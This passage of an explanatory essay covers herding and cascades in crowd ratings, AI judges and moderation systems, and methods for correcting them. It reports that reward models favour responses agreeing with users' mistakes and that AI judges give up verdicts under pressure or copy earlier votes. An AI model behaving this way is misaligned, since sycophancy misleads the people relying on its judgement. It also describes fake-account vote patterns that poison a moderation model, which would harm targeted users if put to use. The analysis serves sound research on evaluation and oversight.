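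Shapira and colleagues found the same kind of bias in real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement with the mistake more common, and the effect grew with the number of responses to pick from. On the remaining questions, this made agreement less common.

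The Community Writer uses a mild version of this selection when it chooses the best of three drafts. If 20% of drafts had a feature that the choosing model always preferred, the feature would appear in 49% of the chosen notes, because that is the share of groups of three with at least one such draft.

### AI judges that see other verdicts

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and can easily put earlier verdicts in a judge's prompt. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how earlier verdicts affect later ones, repeating the music experiment of Salganik, Dodds and Watts with AI systems in place of teenagers. They used 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs, and created thousands of agents from each model by giving copies of it different invented personalities. Each agent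 chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

As in the original experiment, only some agents saw how often earlier ones had recommended each song. By the study's measure, seeing these counts shifted the agents' recommendations away from their independent choices much more than it had shifted people's. The average shift was about nine times as large when the songs appeared in random order and four times as large when the most popular came first. In all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among agents choosing independently did.

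The human crowds had also corrected themselves. In 15 of the 16 original worlds, downloads in the second half of the experiment matched the songs' independent popularity more closely than downloads in the first half. The AI agents did not consistently improve, and their average change was close to zero when songs were listed in order of popularity.

Models that reason before answering herded less, as did models with higher scores on a general test of ability. GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding when popular songs were listed first. More capable models may therefore herd less on simple tasks like this one, though a model that herded less did not necessarily correct itself. The comparison with people is rough because the original participants listened to real music and could sample as many songs as they liked. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, they herded less, probably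 because the counts had less influence on what they read.

Other experiments put a single model under direct pressure from a group. They adapt a test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose participants went along with a unanimous wrong answer about 32% of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), for example, the prompt lists seven previous participants who all gave the same wrong answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed to some extent. The models readily adopted an answer close to their own and almost never adopted one far from it. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five.

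The cascade model would predict the first result, since a judge should resist the group when its own evidence is strong. The second suggests that models don't simply count each extra verdict as an independent opinion. But small shifts can add up, and the paper suggests that someone could move a model far from its own view through a series of plausible steps. A judge that would have given an essay 6 out of 10 might give it 7 after seeing other 7s, and a later judge might then move from 7 to 8.

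Judges can also abandon a verdict without any new evidence. Wu asked language models to choose between two responses and then pressed them to change their minds. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91%. Many of the same models reliably objected when Wu calmly misreported their choice, so they could identify the verdict they had abandoned under pressure.

Keeping the verdicts separate would prevent this kind of influence, but copies of one model would still lack the varied judgement of a crowd. When Hashemi and colleagues randomly split the agents that saw no counts in half, the two halves produced almost the same ranking. Polling a thousand copies therefore measures one model's preferences very precisely, but doesn't remove any consistent difference between those preferences and the overseer's.

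### Raters who consult the same assistant

If human raters all ask the same AI assistant for advice, one mistake by the assistant can affect every rater's judgement. This can happen without an information cascade, even when raters don't see each other's votes.

If 25 people vote independently on whether an answer is correct, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. Now suppose each person has a 60% chance of adopting the advice of the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and otherwise votes their own opinion. Individual accuracy rises to 76%, but the majority is now right only about 80% of the time, because when the assistant is wrong, only 28% of people vote correctly and the majority is almost always wrong too.

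A large panel can overrule the assistant's mistakes only if fewer than about 29% of its members follow the assistant's advice. Above that level, fewer than half the votes are correct whenever the assistant is wrong, and adding more raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the same problem for raters who share stressful working conditions. They use a standard formula from survey research, in which N raters who work in groups of n are worth only

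N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent raters, where ρ is the correlation between the judgements of people in the same group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are worth about 48. Nobody has measured this correlation among the people who label AI training data, so the figures are only an illustration. A shared bias also doesn't average out. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points in the same direction, the average shifts by three points however many labels there are.

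AI advice could still be useful if it helped people check answers themselves. Li and colleagues suggest showing Community Notes raters two AI systems' arguments, one for a note and one against it, and letting the raters decide. These systems would need to make different mistakes from the system that wrote the note. If a rater asked Grok about a note that another version of Grok had drafted, both versions might accept the same false source.

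Developers often check label quality by measuring how often raters agree, so they could easily mistake the effect of a shared assistant for an improvement. In the example with 25 voters, two voters would agree 58% of the time without the assistant and 75% of the time with it, but the majority would be wrong ten times as often with the assistant.

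## Detecting cascades and collecting better ratings

A site can check how well its tally predicts the overseer's judgement by asking the overseer to judge a sample of items. The scores should be hidden, since the overseer might otherwise copy the crowd too. The site then plots the share of items the overseer approves against the tally. If the tally is a good proxy, the curve rises, so the overseer approves a larger share of items with 50 net upvotes than of items with five. High scores are rare, so the site should draw a separate random sample from each range of scores.

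Where the curve is flat, a higher score no longer means a better chance of approval. The flatness can come from either a cascade or standing disagreement. The table shows the moderator's approval rate at each score in Johnicholas's forum, where 60% of posts are good and each reader judges a post correctly 80% of the time.

| Net score | Voting in turn, moderator right 90% of the time | Independent votes, moderator right 90% of the time | Independent votes, moderator right 79% of the time |
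|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 79% | 79% | 71% |
| +2 | 79% | 87% | 77% |
| +3 | 79% | 89% | 78% |
| +10 | 79% | 90% | 79% |

When readers vote in turn, copying starts with the first upvote and the curve is flat throughout. In the last column, nobody copies, and the readers are almost certainly right about a post at +3, but the moderator often judges it differently. The two sites' curves look the same from +3 upwards, but hiding the votes would raise the first site's approval rate for high-scoring posts to 90% and leave the other's unchanged. The curves differ at +1 and +2, but real readers vary too much in skill for that difference to be a reliable way to tell the sites apart.

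### Separating copying from disagreement

The most direct test is to hide the scores of randomly chosen items, as a commenter called anonym suggested under Johnicholas's post in 2009. Suppose the overseer agrees with the tally on 70% of the items with visible scores and 78% of those with hidden scores. Showing the scores then lowers agreement by eight percentage points. The other 22 points are standing disagreement between the crowd and the overseer, plus some chance error if the items have few votes. If the site also sorts by score, hiding the scores doesn't remove position bias, so a test of the whole aggregation loss has to randomise the order as well.

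A site can also show people false scores. Another commenter, MichaelHoward, proposed showing scores that were too high to half the users and too low to the other half. TurnTrout's post *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* prompted a similar suggestion, to add random noise to the displayed scores and check whether each person's votes follow it. The noise is unrelated to quality, so any correlation must come from the display. This would show which voters copy most, and a model that predicts the overseer could give their votes less weight. But false scores mislead people who use them to decide what to read, and anonym warned that users who suspected an experiment would behave differently.

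Having parallel groups rate the same items, each with its own running score, avoids the deception. Copying makes similar groups' ratings differ from one another, whereas standing disagreement among raters doesn't. The test can miss a cascade that starts from something all the groups see, such as an automatic quality label or a famous author's name, because every group's ratings then shift in the same direction.

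A site can compare early votes with late ones without running an experiment, as long as it records when people voted. It takes items that had the same score after ten votes and checks whether the next ten votes help to predict the overseer's verdict. If people vote independently, the second ten are as informative as the first. In a cascade, the second ten are all alike and add no information. If the crowd and the overseer disagree, both sets predict the verdict equally badly. The comparison can mislead when different people arrive at different times, for example when an author's friends vote first.

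Small sites may not have enough votes for any of this. TurnTrout's post describes a 2013 test in which the writer gwern randomly upvoted or downvoted new LessWrong posts by eight authors and left a comment giving a reason. A month later, the two groups' average scores differed by about ten points, which could have been due to chance. A member of the site's team said in the same discussion that they had learned almost nothing useful from hundreds of hours spent on randomised tests of social platforms.

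### Hiding or delaying the score

Since 2013, Reddit has let a community's moderators hide the score of each new comment for up to a day. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 34 programming and data science communities that used this setting with 34 similar ones that didn't.

| | Scores visible | Scores hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
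| Poor replies per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Replies with links per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Blocks of computer code per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The last three rows cover only posts that received a reply. Tausczik and Cupani suggest that visible scores discourage people from joining in but reward those who make an effort, such as writing out code for someone else. Moderators chose the setting, so other differences between the communities may explain some of the results. A reply counted as "poor" if moderators had deleted it or its score was zero or less, and hiding scores could change how people vote. Tausczik and Cupani couldn't check whether votes became more independent, because Reddit doesn't release the time of each vote.

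Half of the communities hid scores for an hour or less, and readers could still sort comments by score. A delay measured in votes would make more sense than one measured in hours. A majority of 25 independent votes is much more reliable than a cascade, so a site that revealed the score only after 25 votes would lose little even if everyone copied the majority after that. But most comments never get 25 votes, so their scores would never be shown.

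TurnTrout proposed hiding a comment's score for its first hour, or moving it below the text so that people would read the comment before seeing what others thought. The member of LessWrong's team replied that they read perhaps 10% of what they scroll past, and need some sign of quality before starting. They also give a strong upvote to comments that have attracted unfair early downvotes, often removing it once others have voted, and they can't do this if the score is hidden. A post that falls to −5 disappears from the site's list of all posts. By the end of the exchange they were inclined to accept a delay for comments but not for posts, because early downvotes reduce a post's visibility more.

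A site can let readers choose whether to see names and scores. Soon after Johnicholas's post, another LessWrong user wrote the "anti-kibitzer", a browser script that hides authors' names and vote counts. Its creator found good arguments in comments by people they had been too quick to dismiss as trolls. Other users missed the names. One wanted to know when they were reading a particular author who made good points but tended to skip over difficulties. In the discussion of TurnTrout's post, one reader described hiding the scores when they first joined the site, losing much of their motivation to read, and turning the scores back on about a week later.

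The script can't improve the tally much as long as blind votes are counted in the same total as other votes. If the site recorded which votes were blind, it could report them separately or give them more weight. Some LessWrong users disliked the idea of extra weight, partly because people would have to give up useful information to make their votes count fully. Readers can also roughly infer comments' scores from their order.

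### Asking for opinions separately

A site can ask voters for a first impression and then reveal the total, instead of hiding it from everyone. In the 2009 discussion, a commenter called Erik suggested two votes on each post, one before considering the consensus and one after, with a separate count for each. The first count would preserve people's own evidence. Erik doubted that the second was worth having, since anyone could work out an updated opinion from the first. Voting twice adds a step and would probably reduce the number of votes. It also works only if the page hides the score until the first vote.

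Random display order removes the advantage of being near the top, but most readers come to a site for its best material and would see more bad material instead. A site could limit the harm by showing a random order without scores to only 5% of visitors. If a comment would normally get 1,000 readers, and 50 people read it in the random order without seeing its score, the share of those 50 who liked it would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to find a good comment stuck at the bottom, but not to rank two comments of similar quality.

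Juries deal with copying, position bias and the tendency of the keenest people to vote most. Wagner (2020), in *Crowdvoting Judgment*, describes a jury scheme on Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming network. When a user complained about something such as an offensive nickname, the system picked other users at random, and each had a short time to decide alone whether it broke the rules. Wagner finds that small juries are the most efficient, and that correlation between jurors' votes makes juries less accurate. A site has to find people willing to judge whatever it sends them, and pay staff to handle any complaints that volunteers can't judge accurately enough.

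### Adjusting votes that people have already cast

Sites with years of votes cast under visible scores can try to estimate how people would have voted if the scores had been hidden. Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, assume that a vote against a clear majority is harder to cast and so carries more evidence. If one answer gets three upvotes and then three downvotes, and another gets alternating upvotes and downvotes, both have a score of zero. Their model rates the first answer slightly lower because its downvotes went against a larger majority. An answer with three downvotes followed by three upvotes would rate highest of the three.

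Lee and colleagues call their model the Chinese Voting Process, after a standard statistical model in which restaurant customers prefer crowded tables. In their model, a reader first picks an answer, favouring those near the top, and then votes it up or down depending on its quality, its length and the earlier votes. The model needs the whole sequence of votes, because the same final total can arise in many ways. They tested it on Amazon reviews and 82 StackExchange forums. The model's quality estimates tracked the tone of readers' comments more consistently than the sites' own rankings did.

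Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) extended this approach in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*. In their model, the chance that a vote on an answer is an upvote is

σ(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D)),

where σ is the logistic function and q is the answer's quality. R is the share of earlier votes that were upvotes, L is the answer's length relative to the others, and D is its place on the page, with 1 at the top. The numbers λ, ν and β measure how strongly each of these sways voters. After fitting the model to the votes, the method estimates how people would have voted if every answer had faced the same mixture of positions and earlier votes.

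In an invented example, let λ be 2 and β be 1, and ignore length. Answer A is at the top with 90% upvotes so far, and answer B is in fifth place with 50%. The next voter has an 80% chance of upvoting each. The model gives B a higher q because B has the same chance of an upvote despite its lower position and smaller share of upvotes. If each were at the top with 50% upvotes, the chance of an upvote would be about 64% for A and 85% for B.

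The method assumes that, after adjusting for length, nothing else affects both an answer's standing and the next vote. But quality affects both, because good answers rise to the top and then attract more upvotes. The model can separate quality from popularity only where an answer's position or earlier votes change over time. It also leaves out the author's reputation and has no data on people who read an answer without voting. Most votes on these sites are upvotes, so the model has little variation to learn from.

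Liu and colleagues tested the method on 120 StackExchange communities. They had no overseer's verdicts, so they judged the rankings against the tone of the comments under each answer and against a helpfulness rating from GPT-4o, which saw the question, the answer and its comments. By either measure, the adjusted ranking beat both the raw score and the Chinese Voting Process in about three quarters of the communities.

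The adjusted rankings were still far from the standard. In the politics community, their rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings was 0.26, compared with 0.08 for the raw scores. Ignoring ties, the adjusted ranking therefore agreed with GPT-4o on the order of a pair of answers about 63% of the time, and the raw score about 54% of the time. Even on artificial votes generated from the method's own equation, the correlation with true quality was only 0.49, almost the same as for the older model, so much of what voters thought evidently could not be recovered from those votes.

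GPT-4o is also a weak stand-in for an overseer. It may share the crowd's bias toward confident or thorough-looking answers, and because it was shown the comments, its ratings aren't a separate check on the comment test. People who comment can also see the score. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts AI ratings in place of human ones for some low-stakes, well-defined tasks, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for questions that involve normative judgement. A few hundred verdicts from each community's own moderators would have shown whether the adjustment brings the ranking closer to what an overseer wants.

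### When more ratings correct the error

Averages can recover from copying if people copy only partly. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, model each new rating as a mixture of the ratings already on display, with weight γ, and the rater's own opinion, with weight 1 − γ. They prove that the average converges on what the crowd would say independently, as long as γ stays below some limit less than 1. Every rating then adds some new evidence. A fixed number of fake ratings doesn't prevent convergence, because genuine ones eventually outweigh them.

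The average rating can converge slowly. With a simple average, an early error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1−γ), where n is the number of ratings. Suppose a hotel's first ten ratings are one star too high on average. After 1,000 ratings, the remaining error would be about 0.01 stars if nobody copied (γ = 0), 0.06 if γ were 0.4, and 0.4 if γ were 0.8. Xie and colleagues estimate an average γ of 0.37 for 284 Amazon products and 0.42 for 111 hotels on TripAdvisor. Each had at least 2,000 ratings, and very few items have that many. The estimates also assume that quality stays the same. If a hotel improved after a renovation, its later ratings would resemble one another more than its earlier ones, which could show up in the model as copying.

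Giving recent ratings more weight speeds up the correction, by a calculated 41% on Amazon and 62% on TripAdvisor. Too much weight on recent ratings throws away good data from older ones, and if nobody copies earlier ratings, the plain average is best.

The theorem applies to the partial influence that most experiments on real sites have found. It doesn't contradict the cascade model, because in a strict cascade γ is 1 and no new evidence arrives. But even a fully converged rating gives only the crowd's own opinion, so any standing disagreement with the overseer remains.

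### Calibrating on the overseer's verdicts

Calibration replaces a score's face value with the overseer's actual approval rate at that score. In Johnicholas's forum, a sample would show that the moderator approves posts scored +10,000 no more often than posts scored +10, and the site could tell readers this.

It could not show them which of those posts are bad. About 80% of readers privately dislike each bad post, so asking 25 readers separately would expose nearly all the mistakes. But once a cascade has started, readers who dislike a post upvote it like everyone else, so no formula can recover their dislike from the voting record. Calibration makes the site's confidence accurate but doesn't improve its ability to tell good posts from bad.

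The number of verdicts it needs is modest. To estimate how often the overseer and the crowd agree to within m, with 95% confidence, a site needs about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

random items, where a is the true rate of agreement. For a margin of five percentage points, this is 385 items in the worst case, when a is 50%, and 246 if a is 80%. At thirty seconds each, 385 verdicts take a little over three hours. A curve with five ranges of scores needs up to 1,925 verdicts, or 16 hours, for the same precision in each range. Experiments cost more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 78% when scores are hidden, a site needs about 470 verdicts in each group.

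The crowd's votes can reduce the number of verdicts needed from the overseer when the aim is to estimate a site-wide average, such as the share of comments the overseer would approve. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for correcting many predictions with a few trusted labels. Suppose the crowd approves 70% of a site's 100,000 comments. In a random sample of 400, the crowd approves 72% and the moderator 62%. The crowd's approval rate is ten points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the whole site is 70% minus ten points, or 60%.

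If the crowd and the moderator disagree on 20% of the sample, the estimate is accurate to within 4.3 points, compared with 4.8 for the moderator's verdicts alone. A later version of the method weights the votes according to how well they predict the verdicts, which narrows the margin to 3.9. The weighting matters most when the votes predict the verdicts poorly. If the crowd and the moderator approve similar shares of comments but their verdicts have a correlation below about 0.5, the original method is less precise than using the moderator's verdicts alone.

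*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of their correlation with the truth. The table applies this rule to the rough correlations estimated earlier for community moderators and fact-checkers. It shows how many verdicts a site would need to estimate the overseer's approval rate to within five percentage points.

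| Overseer | Verdicts alone | With the tally as it stands | With independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community moderators | 385 | 368 | 350 |
| Fact-checkers | 385 | 303 | 217 |

Chen and colleagues show that, for a simple average, no such method can achieve more than this saving when unlabelled items are plentiful. A site whose moderators disagree with its users can therefore save very little work this way, even if it prevents all copying, whereas a site that wants to match fact-checkers gains much more from independent votes.

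AI developers use the same methods to correct the ratings of AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge is more precise than human evaluation alone, but only in some conditions. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the usual margins of error become unreliable when there are few labels. They are also valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance, so an evaluator can't keep adding labels until the result looks good.

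### Starting from one trusted rater

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011) conclude that a site can find spam and abuse if it knows of just one rater who is right more than half the time. In their model, each item is either good or bad, each rater is right with some unknown probability, and raters make mistakes independently.

The method uses patterns of agreement in the votes to divide items into two groups, then uses a trusted rater's votes to determine which group is good. Suppose three people upvote items 1 and 2 and downvote items 3 and 4, while two others do the opposite. If one of those two is the trusted rater, the method labels items 3 and 4 as good, although most people downvoted them. With thousands of imperfect raters, it finds the main division by calculating the leading eigenvector of a matrix that records how similarly people rated each pair of items.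 Someone who is always wrong is as useful as someone who is always right, because the method can reverse their votes.

Copying breaks the assumption that people vote independently. If one early mistake leads hundreds of people to vote the same way, the method treats their agreement as strong evidence. The trusted rater can't correct this, because their votes only decide which side of the division is good. The same limit applies to lasting disagreements among users. If users divide mainly over politics, the method finds a political division, and making the overseer the trusted rater only determines which party's side counts as good.

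Ghosh and colleagues prove that the method tolerates colluding accounts if they are a very small fraction of raters. In their proof, colluders add at most 6b / (κg) to the error rate, where b is the number of colluders, g is the number of genuine raters, and κ is the average of (2ψ − 1)² for raters who are right with probability ψ. If genuine raters are right 70% of the time, κ is 0.16, and guaranteeing that the added error stays below five percentage points requires fewer than one colluder for every 750 genuine raters. This is a worst-case limit, so the method may do better in practice.

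### Fake accounts that teach the model a signal

An attacker can exploit the overseer's labels, so collecting more of them doesn't necessarily protect a site from manipulation. In the discussion of Christiano's virtual moderation, one participant described how to do this with fake accounts. The attacker finds or posts comments that the moderator will certainly hide, and votes on them in a fixed pattern, with the first account always voting up, the second always down, and so on. The model learns that this pattern predicts a hidden comment. The attacker can then repeat the pattern on any comment they want hidden.

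Suppose the pattern has appeared on half of the hidden comments in the model's training data and 0.1% of the approved ones. A model that multiplies odds would treat the pattern as 500 to 1 evidence against a comment. If each genuine upvote multiplies the odds of approval by 1.5, ten of them multiply the odds by about 58. Starting from even odds, a good comment with the pattern and ten genuine upvotes would have only a 10% chance of approval.

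Christiano replied that a suitable learning algorithm would do nearly as well, on average, as one that ignored the attacker's votes. But an attacker who wants to silence one person needs only a few mistakes, which barely change the average. Christiano also accepted that the attacker controls some of the comments and votes, and can make the moderator's decisions harder to predict. Another participant added that an attacker could use AI to post so much dull material that real readers stopped downvoting it, leaving the model with only the fake accounts to learn from.

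Christiano mostly suggested defences that make fake accounts harder to create, such as charging newcomers a small fee, checking their identity, or relying on existing friendships. Random spot checks can easily miss a small attack. If a moderator reviews a random 1% of comments and the attacker hides 20 comments, the moderator has an 82% chance of reviewing none of them. A site would do better to send the moderator comments whose predicted verdict depends on a few accounts that usually vote together.

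### When to publish the overseer's verdict

Showing voters an overseer's verdict can also correct the crowd directly. Like any public signal, the verdict can break a cascade that has already formed, or start one if it appears too early. The table shows what happens in Johnicholas's forum when a moderator calls a post bad and readers know that the moderator is right 90% of the time.

| When the verdict appears | Odds that the post is good | If the next reader likes it | If the next reader dislikes it |
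|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone votes | 1:6 | 2:3, votes down | 1:24, votes down |
| After an approving cascade has started | 2:3 | 8:3, votes up | 1:6, votes down |

If the moderator's verdict comes first, every reader repeats it and the votes add no information. If a verdict that the post is bad comes after a cascade of approval, the two roughly cancel out and readers go back to voting their own impressions. They then end up rejecting a bad post 95% of the time and a good post that the moderator misjudged 24% of the time. A verdict that a rejected post is good can revive it in the same way, if anyone still sees the post.

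The moderator's reliability also matters. In this forum, a verdict of "bad" breaks an approving cascade if the moderator is right more than 60% of the time. Above 96%, it immediately starts a rejecting cascade instead. Before any votes, a verdict of "good" starts a cascade if the moderator is right more than about 73% of the time, and a verdict of "bad" starts one above about 86%. If the moderator is less reliable than that, the first voter can still disagree with the early verdict.

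Copying the overseer does no harm to that one item if the site only wants the overseer's opinion, but it spoils the votes as evidence. A model trained on them would learn that users agree with the moderator almost perfectly, then do badly on comments the moderator hadn't judged. A site should therefore collect independent votes before it publishes a verdict and leave later votes out of the training data. When Community Notes scores its raters, it similarly ignores ratings made after a note's status is known.
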